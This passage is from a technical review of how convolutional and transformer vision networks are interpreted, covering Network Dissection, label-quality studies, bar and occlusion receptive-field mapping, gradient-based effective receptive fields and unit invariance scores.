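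Places-CNN seems to learn the objects that help to tell scenes apart. Across object classes, the number of channels that detect an object correlated at 0.84 with the number of scene categories for which that object is the most informative one, and at 0.54 with how often the object appears in scenes. However, 115 of the network's 256 pool5 channels did not detect objects, and Zhou and colleagues could not rule out that the network also relies on textures or parts.

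### Network Dissection

Asking people to name every channel is slow, and free-form answers are hard to compare between networks. In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues replaced these answers with Broden, a labelled dataset that combines several existing collections. It covers 1,197 concepts: objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels.

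For each channel, the method finds the activation level that the channel exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the dataset. It enlarges the channel's grid to the size of the image, lining up each value with the centre of its receptive field, and marks all the pixels above that level. It then compares the marked pixels with the pixels that carry a given label, using a measure called *intersection over union* (IoU):

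IoU = (pixels that are both marked and labelled) / (pixels that are marked, labelled or both)

The sums run over the whole dataset. The channel gets the label with the highest score, and counts as a detector if the score is above 0.04. This threshold is low: if a channel marks 100 pixels and 100 pixels carry the label "lamp", an overlap of only 8 pixels gives an IoU of 8/192, or 0.042, and the channel counts as a lamp detector. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

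The results by layer resemble the earlier ones, with colours and textures dominating conv1 and conv2 and more objects and parts in conv5. The automatic labels are less reliable than human ones, particularly in early layers. For channels whose description people agreed on, Bau and colleagues asked raters whether each label fit the patches that activated the channel most strongly. At conv5, 71% of the automatic labels fit, compared with 91% of the human ones. The gap was wider at conv1, at 37% against 82%, because Broden has few concepts for simple patterns, and a channel can't get a good label if Broden lacks the concept it responds to.

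Bau and colleagues also tested whether single channels are worth labelling. Earlier work had found random mixtures of units to be as interpretable as the units themselves. If so, a label such as "lamp" would not distinguish a channel from a random mixture of channels. They rotated the 256 channels of conv5 at random, so that each new channel was a weighted sum of the old ones. The rotation loses no information, since the next layer could undo it exactly and the network would classify every image as before. But the number of distinct concepts with a matching channel fell by 80%. Training therefore aligns concepts with individual channels to some extent, although a network can classify just as well without this alignment.

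### How well the labels fit

The crowd workers saw only the images that activated a channel most strongly, and a theme that fits those images may not fit the ones that activate it less. Gale and colleagues applied an approximate version of the precision measure to AlexNet, using ImageNet categories in place of workers' descriptions. One unit in the first fully connected layer had a precision of 0.98 for monarch butterflies, so it counts as a butterfly detector under the 75% rule. But the 60 images that activated it most strongly included only 59 of the 1,241 monarchs in the set. The other monarchs were spread over the whole range of activations, and the unit's response to 72 of them was zero.

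Gale and colleagues also found that almost all the images above the threshold that best separates monarchs from other images do not show monarchs. This is weaker evidence against the detector than it seems, because only about 1 in 580 of the images shows a monarch, so even a good detector would produce many more false alarms than hits.

A label can also be too broad. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give the example of a unit that responds to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Only the three pictures of pets activate it, so raters who look only at those three give both "pet" and "animal" a perfect score. IoU gives "pet" a score of 1 and "animal" 0.5, because it also counts the animals that leave the unit inactive. Of the 18 scoring methods they tested, only five, including IoU, reliably penalised labels that were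 too broad or too narrow.

In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) then tested labels against a unit's responses to all images, including those that activated it only weakly. They took 100 random units from a late layer of each of two ImageNet classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (a network that splits the image into patches and has few or no convolutions). Raters judged which images contained the concept named by the label, and the score was the correlation between their answers and the unit's activation. The best of five labelling methods averaged only 0.19, where 1 would be perfect.

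Some of this is noise, because raters were wrong about 13% of the time. This matters most for rare concepts. If 1 image in 1,000 shows a lizard, raters will mislabel well over 100 other images as lizards for every real one. The study corrected for this statistically, but probably not completely. With a vision-language model in place of the raters, the same labelling method still scored only 0.24 and 0.30 on the two networks, so noise is not the main problem. A single short label doesn't describe most late units very well. Network dissection scored 0.12 on the ResNet-50, probably because Broden lacks the animal species that late ImageNet layers distinguish.

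The winning method was the only one of the five to fit its labels to the whole range of activations. More recent work has moved in a similar direction. In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) add images that resemble the top ones but barely activate the unit, and find that this improves the labels. *LINE* (2026) uses a language model to propose labels iteratively, with no extra training. It first reduces each channel to one number per image, so its scoring doesn't use the receptive field, which Zhou and colleagues needed for their cut-outs.

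Even an imperfect label can point to something the network uses. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) dissected a VGG-16 scene classifier and found a channel in the last convolutional layer that matched airplanes with an IoU of only 0.09. On ImageNet photographs, which the network had not trained on, a simple threshold on this channel separated airplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy (guessing gives 50%).

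They also set channels to zero to see which categories lost accuracy. The four channels that mattered most for "ski resort" were labeled snow, mountain, house and tree, and removing them cut accuracy on that category from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the top 20 cut it to 53.5%, close to chance, while accuracy over all scenes hardly changed. This is good evidence that the channels matter for recognizing ski resorts, but weaker evidence that the labels are correct, since removing a channel has the same effect regardless of its label.

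### Bars instead of photographs

Physiologists can't show an animal 200,000 photographs for every cell. They usually find a receptive field with spots or bars of light, as Hubel and Wiesel did, and they have no independent way to check the result in an animal. Fu (2023) tried the bar method on three trained networks where the result can be checked, AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, in *Mapping Visual Receptive Fields in Convolutional Neural Networks*, a master's thesis at the University of Washington.

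The stimuli were 33,984 black or white bars in four lengths, three aspect ratios and eight orientations, at positions covering the whole theoretical field. To map a channel, Fu kept the bars that produced more than half the strongest bar's response and added up their images, each weighted by its response. A second map used the bars that suppressed the response most. Fu left out the earliest layers, whose fields of 21 pixels or less are too small for recognisable bars.

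To make the reference map, or "ground truth", Fu searched 50,000 ImageNet photographs for the 100 patches that activated each channel most and averaged their guided backpropagation pictures. This is an odd choice of ground truth because, as Mahendran and Vedaldi showed, such pictures may depend very little on the chosen unit. Fu also had doubts about the maps, because most of those in AlexNet's later layers were featureless blobs in the middle of the theoretical field. To check them, Fu repeated the measurement with random patches, as Zhou and colleagues had done, and got almost identical maps.

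The agreement supports the rough location of the fields but is weaker evidence about their details. Both methods used the same photographs, and two central blobs surrounded by zeros will correlate strongly even if their details differ.

Fu compared the bar maps with the reference maps in three ways:

- *Correlation between pixels.* This showed no clear trend across AlexNet's layers, but Fu considered it unreliable because the many near-zero pixels inflate it.
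- *IoU of the two fields.* In AlexNet it was highest at conv2 and then fell. It also fell with depth in VGG-16.
- *Position of the centre.* Fu fitted a two-dimensional bell curve to each map and correlated the centres across channels. For horizontal position in AlexNet's conv2, the correlation was 0.81 for the excitatory maps and 0.56 for the suppressive ones. In deeper layers it dropped quickly.

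Part of the drop in the last measure is a statistical effect. The reference centres in deep layers all lie close to the middle of the field, and when one variable hardly varies, even small errors in the other greatly weaken the correlation. But the errors were also large, since the centres of the bar maps were widely scattered.

ResNet-18 did not follow the pattern. Its IoU peaked at the sixth convolution, and the correlation between centres rose and fell from layer to layer. Fu suspected that the shortcut connections were the cause but did not establish this. In several of the last layers, the theoretical field is also larger than the image, which makes the maps hard to interpret.

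Bars fail mainly because they hardly activate the later layers. In AlexNet, the best bar usually produced less than half the average response to the ten best photographic patches, and no channel responded more strongly to a bar than to its best photograph. For many channels, no bar produced a positive response, so the map was blank. The comparison somewhat favours photographs, because the search covered millions of photographic patches per channel but only 34,000 bars, and the maximum of a larger set tends to be higher. This difference is unlikely to explain the blank maps, though.

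Colour explains some of the failures. One channel in AlexNet's conv3 responds to magenta spots near the middle of its field, but mapping with black and white bars placed the field off to one side. Using bars in eight colours corrected this. Colour improved the maps of some channels, but the decline with depth remained, and a channel's sensitivity to colour did not predict how well black and white bars would map it. Fu concluded that many later channels probably need a combination of texture, colour and shape. Patches of striped grating, which are more complex than bars, produced maps full of large overlapping circles, because the method adds the whole patch to the map even if only a small part of it caused the response.

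Fu's conclusion extends to animals, where researchers still use simple stimuli to locate receptive fields in higher visual areas. The network results don't prove that the same errors occur in animals, but they show that a cell's response to a bar is not enough to be confident about where its receptive field is.

### How occlusion can bias a map

Photographs activate the later layers much better than bars do, but an occlusion map still depends on the size of the patch, what fills it, and which images it is placed on.

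The effect of patch size is the easiest to demonstrate. *Grad-CAM* (2016), which introduced a popular kind of heatmap for classifiers, includes occlusion maps made with squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide, and uses 35 as a compromise between sharpness and smoothness. *SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) shows a photograph of a burning match in which the region that appears to support the label grows with the patch. Both examples concern the classifier's output, but the same problem applies to single units.

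Zhou and colleagues used 11 × 11 patches at every layer. Such a patch covers a third of the theoretical field at pool1 and 0.3% of it at pool5. If a pool5 unit still responds when a small piece of an object is hidden, the patch will have little effect even in places that matter, and the measured field will be too small. Some of the apparent shrinkage from 94% to 37% of the theoretical width could therefore come from the patch. Fu avoided this by making the patch a tenth as wide as the theoretical field, or about 19 pixels for a field of 195.

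Even a patch of the right size tests only one region at a time. Suppose a unit takes the maximum of two inputs, one responding to a dog's left eye and the other to its right, each with a value of 5. Covering either eye leaves the maximum at 5, so the map is blank at both, although covering both eyes would reduce the response to zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that occlusion measures what a patch contributes only when the rest of the image is visible. The result is biased if the patch and its surroundings depend on each other, as neighbouring parts of a photograph nearly always do.

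The choice of fill matters because any fill can itself change the response. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that blacking out pixels skews a classifier's predictions towards unrelated classes, so some of the measured change comes from the black shape rather than the loss of what it covers. Fu points out that a channel that responds to fine texture may also respond to random pixels, in which case covering an important region with them changes little. Random pixels can also lower the response if they cover a spot where the channel responds more strongly to a blank area.

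Fu therefore recorded the absolute size of each change, which catches effects in both directions but mixes exciting and suppressing regions in one map. A more principled option is to fill the covered area with many plausible contents and average the results, but that requires a good model of what images look like. A simpler solution with vision transformers is to leave out the covered patches, and *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* found that this substantially reduces the bias. An ordinary convolutional network can't do this because it needs a value at every pixel.

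Finally, the map depends on the images used to make it. The images that activate the channel most strongly all contain something it responds to, so covering parts of them mainly shows where that thing was. The map is likely to miss regions that suppress the channel, because an image that strongly suppresses it would not be among those chosen. Fu included the 100 most suppressive patches for this reason. In one conv2 channel of AlexNet, bright spots on the left of the field excited the channel and bright spots in the middle suppressed it, so a map from the top images alone would have shown only part of the region that affects its response.

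## Measuring receptive fields with gradients: Luo and colleagues, 2016

Testing a patch at 5,000 positions in an image takes 5,000 runs of the network, and the result depends on the patch. A gradient calculation needs no patch and covers all the pixels at once. The main finding of *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* is that influence is concentrated near the middle of the theoretical field, roughly in a bell curve, and becomes more concentrated with depth.

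### One backward pass

Luo and colleagues take the unit at the centre of a layer's grid, call its response y, and compute the derivative ∂y/∂x for each pixel x. If the derivative is 0.5, raising the pixel by 0.01 raises the response by about 0.005. The size of the effective receptive field depends on how large a derivative the researcher counts as non-negligible.

The calculation uses backpropagation, the procedure that trains the network. In training, a "loss" l measures the network's error, and backpropagation works from the output to the input to find how each value affects it. For a pixel x, the chain rule gives

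∂l/∂x = Σᵢ (∂l/∂yᵢ) × (∂yᵢ/∂x)

where i runs over all the units in the chosen layer. To measure a receptive field, no real loss is necessary. Luo and colleagues set ∂l/∂yᵢ to 1 for the central unit and 0 for the others. Only one term of the sum remains, and ∂l/∂x equals ∂y/∂x. A single backward pass therefore gives the derivative for every pixel.

These derivatives depend only on the weights in a linear network, but in a real classifier they also depend on the image, because rectification blocks different paths for different images. Most published maps are therefore averages over many inputs.

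### Why the field is bell-shaped

Consider a stack of n convolutional layers with one channel each, a stride of 1, no rectification, and every weight equal to 1. Width and height work independently in this case, so a single row of pixels is enough. The backward pass starts with a 1 at the central unit. If the filters are 3 wide, each layer spreads every value over three neighbouring positions and adds up the results:

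- After one layer: 1, 1, 1
- After two layers: 1, 2, 3, 2, 1
- After three layers: 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1

A fourth layer gives the path counts from the earlier example, with 19 in the middle and 1 at each end.

The pattern is easiest to analyse when the filters are 2 wide. A path from the unit to the image then goes either left or right at each layer, and it reaches pixel t if it goes right t times. With n layers, the number of paths to pixel t is the binomial coefficient n!/(t!(n − t)!). For example, with four layers, the numbers of paths to the five pixels are 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1. As n grows, the distribution of paths across pixels approaches a bell curve, or Gaussian.

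Luo and colleagues handle wider filters and unequal weights by treating the weights as probabilities. If a filter's weights w(0), …, w(k − 1) are positive and add up to 1, they define a random walk from the unit down to the image that moves m positions at each layer with probability w(m). The derivative at pixel t equals the probability that the walk ends there. The end point is a sum of n independent steps, so by the central limit theorem its distribution approaches a Gaussian as n grows.

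The variance of the sum is n times the variance of one step. If all k weights are equal, one step has a variance of (k² − 1)/12, so the standard deviation of the field is

σ = √(n(k² − 1)/12)

The theoretical width is n(k − 1) + 1. It grows in proportion to n, while σ grows only with √n. For filters 3 wide:

| Layers | Theoretical width | σ | σ as share of width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41 | 3.7 | 8.9% |
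| 80 | 161 | 7.3 | 4.5% |

Quadrupling the number of layers makes the theoretical field nearly four times as wide but only doubles σ. About 95% of the area under a bell curve lies within two standard deviations of its middle. In the 80-layer network, a central square 29 pixels wide therefore has about 91% of the total influence (95% in each direction) but covers only 3% of the theoretical field. The pixels at the edge have almost no influence on the unit. Even with 20 layers, the middle pixel of a row has about 380 million paths to the unit, while the pixel at either end has one.

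### Random weights and rectification

The proof requires every layer to use the same filter, with no negative weights. Real networks meet neither condition, so Luo and colleagues analyse networks before training, when their weights are random.

If the weights are independent, with mean zero and variance C, the derivative at each pixel averages zero over many random networks, so its variance is more informative. At each step of the backward pass, the variance at one position is C times the sum of the variances in a k × k window of the layer above. Apart from the constant C, this is the same calculation as for weights of 1, so the variance has the same bell shape.

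The typical size of a derivative is the square root of its variance, and the square root of a bell curve is another bell curve, √2 times as wide. A map of squared derivatives therefore looks about 30% narrower than a map of absolute values from the same random network. Researchers have used both, which is one reason to be careful when comparing receptive field sizes between papers.

Rectification multiplies the derivative by 1 where a unit's input was positive and by 0 elsewhere. Luo and colleagues assume that inputs are symmetric around zero, and that these ones and zeros are independent of the weights and of the derivatives from the layers above. Under these assumptions, rectification multiplies the variance by the same constant everywhere and doesn't change its shape. (They give the constant as 1/4. It should be 1/2, since half of the squared values are 1, but the error doesn't affect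 the shape.) Independence is a simplification, because the weights help determine which inputs are positive.

The central limit theorem also describes only the overall distribution. Individual pixels can deviate from the curve in a network of any depth, and this happens in some trained networks.

### Tests on untrained networks

Luo and colleagues first checked the theory on artificial networks with random inputs. The receptive fields were almost perfectly Gaussian without rectification and close to Gaussian with it. In rectified networks, the central output unit is often exactly zero, which blocks every path to it and leaves the whole gradient map blank. Averaging over 100 runs instead of 20 gave smoother maps.

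Luo and colleagues measured the size of a field by counting the pixels with more than 4.55% of the central pixel's value and taking the square root. They describe this threshold as two standard deviations, although a bell curve falls to 4.55% of its peak at about 2.5 standard deviations. They then plotted the size, and the size as a share of the theoretical width, against the number of layers on logarithmic scales. The slopes were 0.56 and −0.43, compared with the 0.5 and −0.5 that the theory predicts.

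The agreement is good, but the two slopes are one result. The architecture determines the theoretical width, which grows almost in proportion to depth, so the second slope must be about 1 less than the first.

Some design choices enlarge the field much faster than extra layers do. Luo and colleagues replaced three of 15 ordinary convolutional layers with layers of stride 2, which greatly increased the effective field. Each stride-2 layer doubles the length, in image pixels, of the random walk's later steps.

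Replacing three layers with dilated convolutions, with dilation factors of 2, 4 and 8, also widened the receptive field. A dilated filter has gaps between its weights, so a 3-wide filter with a factor of 8 combines inputs 8 positions apart. If all the filters are 3 wide with equal weights, the variance of a step is 2/3 times the square of the dilation factor. σ would then rise from 3.2 to 8.0 pixels. The resulting field looked more like a rectangle than a bell. This makes sense because the layer with a factor of 8 alone supplies two thirds of the variance, while the central limit theorem relies on many steps of similar size.

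Skip connections, the shortcuts in residual networks, make the effective field smaller. A signal that takes a shortcut doesn't move sideways at that layer, which reduces the average spread. Dropout, a training method that randomly switches off units, doesn't change the Gaussian shape.

### Trained networks

Training enlarged the effective receptive field in both networks that Luo and colleagues trained on real images. The first was a residual network with 17 blocks and no downsampling, which classified CIFAR-10 images with 89% accuracy. Its theoretical field was 74 × 74 pixels, more than twice as wide as the 32 × 32 images. The effective field grew considerably during training but still did not fill the image.

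The second network labelled every pixel in street scenes from the CamVid dataset. Its theoretical field was 505 pixels wide. Its effective field was about 100 pixels in diameter before training and almost 150 afterwards, which is 30% of the theoretical width. This is close to the 37% that Zhou and colleagues measured at pool5 by occlusion, although the networks, tasks and definitions of size were different. Zhou and colleagues found nearly equal field sizes in their two networks, but both were trained, so their result does not conflict with the growth during training seen here.

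Luo and colleagues suspected that standard starting weights make the field too small, so they tried giving larger weights to the edges of each filter and smaller ones to the centre. This sped up training by 30% in a few runs on CIFAR-10, but the benefit was inconsistent. The theory suggests that the change could not have widened the field much. Even moving all the weight of a 3-wide filter to its two ends raises the variance of a step only from 2/3 to 1, which makes the field 22% wider.

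Larger classifiers do not follow the √n rule. Kim, Choi and colleagues (*Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field*, 2021) measured nine residual-type networks trained on ImageNet. For each network, they averaged all the channels at the centre of the last 7 × 7 grid and computed the gradient of that average for a set of bird photographs. They set negative values to zero, averaged the gradient maps, and fitted a Gaussian. Seven of the nine networks are shown here, with the Gaussian's σ averaged over the two directions.

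| Network | Accuracy | Theoretical width | Fitted σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 435 | 75 |
| ResNet-34 | 73.3% | 899 | 97 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 427 | 64 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.4% | 971 | 60 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 1,451 | 60 |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 78.5% | 427 | 60 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 79.3% | 971 | 77 |

(The theoretical widths differ from those of Araujo, Norris and Sim because implementations of these networks vary.)

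Under the √n rule, σ should grow by about 70% from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152, but it fell slightly. This result limits the rule's scope more than it refutes the rule, because the rule was derived for networks without shortcuts, and a signal in ResNet-152 can bypass most of the additional layers.

Field size was also a poor guide to accuracy. ResNet-34 has the widest effective field of the nine networks and the second-lowest accuracy. Wide-ResNet-50-2 and ResNet-152 are about equally accurate, although their theoretical fields differ in width by a factor of more than three. Field size remained a poor guide after Kim, Choi and colleagues retrained the networks on another set of object photographs.

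The fitted curves also miss a fine checkerboard pattern inside the fields. If a 3-wide filter moves two positions at a time, its windows overlap at every second pixel, and the pixels in the overlaps influence more outputs than their neighbours. This imbalance accumulates over several such layers and is visible even in the gradient of the network's final output, so adjacent pixels can differ greatly in how much they affect that output.

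Kim, Choi and colleagues removed the pattern by adding a row and a column of zeros to each filter that caused it, which made the filter widths even, and then retraining the networks. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell slightly, but the retrained networks did better on a task that required detecting very small changes to an image.

Downsampling seems to matter more than depth in trained networks. Lee, Lee and Kang (2026), in *Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks*, measured σ, averaged over 5,000 photographs, at the end of each of ResNet-50's four stages. It grew by an average factor of 2.29 per stage, close to the stride of 2 between stages.

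They used this result to improve object detectors that combine features from several stages. Before comparing features from two neighbouring stages, their method pools the earlier ones over windows twice as wide, so that both sets describe image regions of similar size. Average precision, a standard score for detectors, was 38.4 with this ratio, 38.2 with equal windows and 38.1 with windows four times as wide. The ratio based on the measurement therefore scored highest, but only by 0.2 to 0.3 points.

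### What the average hides

The gradient map for a single image is sparse and irregular. Averaging the maps over many images produces a smooth blob that shows the network's general layout but almost nothing about a particular response.

Suppose a unit responds to a dog's ear anywhere in its receptive field. In one photograph the ear is 40 pixels to the left of the centre, and in another 40 pixels to the right. Each photograph's gradient map has a small cluster of strong gradients around the ear. When the maps are averaged over thousands of photographs, the clusters form a broad peak in the middle. A unit that works quite differently, responding to a broad central area in every photograph, could have the same average. Averaging across channels, as Kim, Choi and colleagues did, also removes the differences between what the channels respond to.

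Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, replace the average with an *instance-specific effective receptive field*, a map that scores each pixel in one image by its contribution to one feature's value. A contribution is different from a gradient. If a unit has a weight of 5 on a pixel whose value is 0, the gradient is 5, because changing the pixel would change the response, but the pixel contributes 0 to the current response.

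For convolutional networks, the feature is the whole list of channel values at one position, treated as a vector v. Each position i in the layer below contributes a vector cᵢ, and these contributions add up to v. The method gives position i a *sharing ratio* of

μᵢ = ⟨cᵢ, v⟩ / ⟨v, v⟩

where ⟨a, b⟩ is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries. The ratios add up to 1. If v is (3, 4) and two positions contribute (3, 0) and (0, 4), their ratios are 9/25 and 16/25. A contribution that points away from v gets a negative ratio.

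The field of v is the sum of the fields of the positions below it, each multiplied by its ratio. The calculation starts at the pixels, where each pixel's field is itself, and works up layer by layer. Using the whole vector avoids the problem that single units often respond to several unrelated things, but the map can't show what one channel responds to.

Vision transformers need a different method. A transformer represents each image patch as a vector called a token, and its attention layers let every token take in information from every other token. Kim, Han and Kwak apply AttnLRP to features from a sparse autoencoder. AttnLRP is a set of rules for dividing a feature's value among the inputs of each layer, working back to the image.

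### Testing the maps for single images

In the first test, Kim, Han and Kwak combined the fields at the end of a classifier into a map for one class, and compared it with twelve established kinds of heatmap on 752 photographs with the objects outlined. For ResNet-50, the highest point of their full-resolution map was on the object 95.3% of the time, versus 94.6% for Grad-CAM and 65.4% for the plain gradient. A high point on the object does not prove that the map is right, because the classifier may be using the background.

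The fidelity score is more relevant because it measures how well a map matches the effect of removing parts of the image. A 28 × 28 version of their map had the best score on ResNet-50, at 0.142. The full-resolution version scored 0.082, above the plain gradient's 0.063 but below Grad-CAM's 0.128. These results support the general location shown in the maps better than the fine detail.

They also tried to manipulate the maps. For 100 pairs of photographs, they altered one image imperceptibly so that its map would resemble the other's, while the network's output stayed nearly the same. The maps from their method changed less than those from the five other full-resolution methods they attacked.

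The test on single features used CLIP, a transformer trained to match images with captions. Starting from a blank image, Kim, Han and Kwak added patches in order of their scores and recorded how quickly the feature's activation recovered. AttnLRP's maps gave the fastest recovery, ahead of plain gradients, and generally beat the simpler method of first adding the patches where the feature was most active. A mostly blank image is unlike anything in the training data, so this test has the same weakness as occlusion with a grey square.

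In transformers, a feature can be active far from the evidence for it. This was rare in early layers and became more common with depth. One feature in a late layer was strongest at seemingly arbitrary patches. Its fields covered three round objects in one image, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third, so the researchers named it "Three". Another feature, which they named "Despair", was most active on a patch of background, while its field was centred on spilled pills. These are selected examples, but they show why cutting out the most active patches, as Zhou and colleagues did for a convolutional network, can fail for a transformer.

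### Transformers and state-space models

Attention connects every patch to every other patch, so a transformer's theoretical receptive field is the whole image from the first layer on, and only its measured receptive field can differ between layers.

In *Transformers Self-Organize Like Newborn Visual Systems When Trained in Prenatal Worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) used this method to test whether transformers can learn receptive fields that grow with depth. They trained small transformers with four to six layers on up to 160,000 frames of simulated retinal waves, the bursts of activity that spread across the retina before birth. The training made the network represent frames from the same 300 milliseconds similarly and other frames differently. To measure a layer's receptive field, they averaged its tokens near the centre, computed the gradient of that average with respect to each pixel,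 and took the spatial variance of the gradients' absolute values.

Field size barely increased from layer to layer before training but increased clearly afterward, and more so in models that had seen more frames. When the researchers scrambled the order of the frames, the increase nearly disappeared. The growth came from learning, unlike in convolutional networks, and it depended on images that change smoothly over time.

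These models were not image classifiers, and the field measurements used only 29 frames of one rotating object. Spatial variance is also very sensitive to faint gradients far from the centre. If a tenth of the gradient in a compact spot moves 30 pixels away, the variance rises from 50 to about 135. A larger variance could therefore mean that the whole field has widened, or only that it has gained a weak background. Pandey and colleagues conclude that transformers and brains learn in common ways, but a shared trend in field size falls well short of establishing that.

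State-space models are a newer alternative to transformers. They process the patches one after another and keep a running summary, which takes less computation than comparing every patch with every other. But because they process the patches in one direction, a patch near the top of the image gets no information from patches further down. *SF-Mamba* (Yoshimura, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) adds an extra token at each end of the sequence and swaps the two between layers. The token that has collected information from the whole image then comes first in the next layer, where every patch can use it.

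Gradient maps were a good way to check this design. In MambaVision, the model they started from, the map for a central position was missing most of the lower part of the image after the first state-space layers. With the swap, the map extended about equally far above and below. ImageNet accuracy rose only from 82.2% to 82.5%. MambaVision's later attention layers already carry information in both directions, and in a version without attention the swap raised accuracy more, from 80.2% to 81.0%.

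*Vision-TTT* (Kong, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared the receptive fields of several designs, including a new model that updates a small set of weights as it reads through an image. The central position's field covered the whole image in the new model, in the transformer DeiT and in the state-space model Vim. The smallest versions of these models have 6 to 7 million weights each, and their accuracy on ImageNet is 77.7% for the new model, 72.2% for DeiT and 76.1% for Vim. Since the fields are equally wide in all three, width can't explain the new model's advantage. Kong and colleagues suggest that the reason may be that its field spreads out from the centre in all directions, but they did not test this.

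### Wide maps and distant pixels

A wide gradient map shows that small changes to distant pixels would change a unit's response, but it does not show whether those pixels affect the classifier's answer.

Small effects need not add up. Suppose 1,000 distant pixels have gradients of 0.01, half of them positive and half negative. A map of absolute values shows a total influence of 10, but brightening the whole region evenly does not change the response because the positive and negative effects cancel. The map could look the same if the unit responded to something meaningful in the region.

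Most of these maps describe a position in an intermediate layer, and the later layers may give that position little weight. Even if a distant region changes the final scores, the predicted label may stay the same. For example, if "cat" scores 12 and "dog" scores 3, a distant region that adds 0.5 to "cat" doesn't change the label.

Gradients also describe only the effect of very small changes to the image. Replacing a distant object with empty background is a large change that may switch many rectified units on or off, so the gradient at the original image can be a poor predictor of its effect. The direct test is to replace the distant region and see whether the classification changes, though it is difficult to choose what to replace it with. Some classifiers that use only small patches are still fairly accurate, so a network could have a very wide receptive field that contributes little to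 its accuracy.

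## Scoring the invariance of single units: Goodfellow and colleagues, 2009

Zeiler and Fergus measured invariance with raw distances between features, which are hard to compare across layers. Goodfellow and colleagues had already proposed a score for single units that accounts for selectivity, so that a dead unit can't rank as the most invariant.

### The firing-rate score

The score treats a unit as a detector that either fires or doesn't. The calculation has five steps:

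1. Show the unit a large set of random inputs, and set a threshold that its response exceeds for 1% of them. This share is the global firing rate, G.
2. Find the inputs that drive the unit close to its maximum.
3. Transform each of these inputs by a range of small amounts, for example by rotations of less than 15 degrees.
4. Count how often the unit still fires. The share of transformed copies above the threshold is the local firing rate, L.
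5. Divide L by G.

Suppose a unit fires for 400 of 1,000 transformed copies. L is 0.4 and G is 0.01, so the score is 40. With G at 0.01, the highest possible score is 100, which the unit would get if it fired for every copy. If the transformation destroyed whatever the unit responds to, the unit would fire for about 10 of the copies, as it would for random inputs, and the score would be 1. A unit that fires for everything also scores 1, because L and G are then both 1.

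Some units signal a feature with a low value instead of a high one. For units that could do this, Goodfellow and colleagues flipped the sign of the response if that gave a better score.

To score a network, Goodfellow and colleagues averaged the invariance scores of only the top-scoring units in its deepest layer. A network might use some units to represent an object's identity, others its position and others its orientation. The position units should respond differently when the object moves, so averaging over all units would penalise the network for having them.

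### Gratings and videos

The first version of the test uses gratings, which are patterns of parallel stripes. The brightness at point (x, y) is

I(x, y) = b + a sin(ω(x cos θ + y sin θ − φ))

where b is the average brightness, a the contrast, ω the frequency of the stripes, θ their orientation and φ their phase, which sets their position. After finding the grating that excites a unit most, the researchers varied φ to test for translation and θ to test for rotation.

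The second version uses videos of natural scenes, filmed at 60 frames per second. The random inputs are patches from the videos, and the transformed copies of a patch are the patches at the same place up to five frames earlier or later. Separate videos contain translations, rotations in the plane of the image, and three-dimensional rotations, which change the viewing angle and can't be tested with gratings.

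Across 378 single-layer networks, the video and grating tests gave similar results for translation but agreed less closely for rotation. Goodfellow and colleagues had rotated the camera by hand, which added small movements of other kinds. They checked whether the rotation videos were measuring translation instead, and found no clear relationship between the rotation and translation video scores.

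The grating test also prevents any unit from scoring close to 100 for both translation and rotation. It used 4 frequencies, with orientations and phases in steps of a twentieth of the range. If that means 21 values of each, there are 1,764 gratings, and a unit is allowed to fire for only about 18 of them, fewer than the 21 phases of a single orientation. A unit that responded equally to every orientation and phase at one frequency would be perfectly invariant to both changes, but it would fire for a quarter of all the gratings and score only 4.

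### Results for networks trained without labels

Most of the networks were autoencoders, which took patches of 14 × 14 pixels and learned to reproduce them from the responses of their hidden units. The researchers regularised single-layer autoencoders to varying degrees with weight decay, which penalises large weights, and a sparsity constraint, which keeps units inactive most of the time. The invariance score, averaged over all units, was 25.88 for the network with neither and 32.41 for the best network. The best networks had learned edge detectors. Networks whose units had all learned nearly the same function scored very low.

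Adding layers helped less. Goodfellow and colleagues tried 73 combinations of weight decay, then retrained the best network of each depth 100 times from different random weights. Going from one layer to three improved the score by only a few points, although the improvement was highly statistically significant. Deeper networks lost a little invariance to translation and gained more invariance to both kinds of rotation.

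Convolutional deep belief networks gained much more. They also learn without labels, one layer at a time, but they share weights across positions and pool over neighbouring units.

| Test | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grating, translation | 68.7 | 95.3 | 38% |
| Grating, rotation | 52.3 | 77.8 | 49% |
| Video, translation | 15.2 | 23.0 | 51% |
| Video, 3-D rotation | 10.7 | 19.3 | 80% |

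Since the designers built tolerance to small shifts into these networks, the translation results mainly confirm that the score detects known invariance. The larger receptive fields in the second layer also contribute to the result. Pooled units have fields 11 pixels wide in the first layer and 31 in the second, so a 3-pixel shift moves the pattern by about a quarter of the first field but a tenth of the second. The gain in invariance to 3-D rotation is more interesting because nobody designed the networks for it, although larger fields may help there too.

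None of these networks had learned to classify anything. Goodfellow and colleagues also checked how much information individual units carried about object categories in a standard set of photographs, and no network gave good results. These experiments therefore don't show whether image classifiers become more invariant with depth.

### Testing trained classifiers

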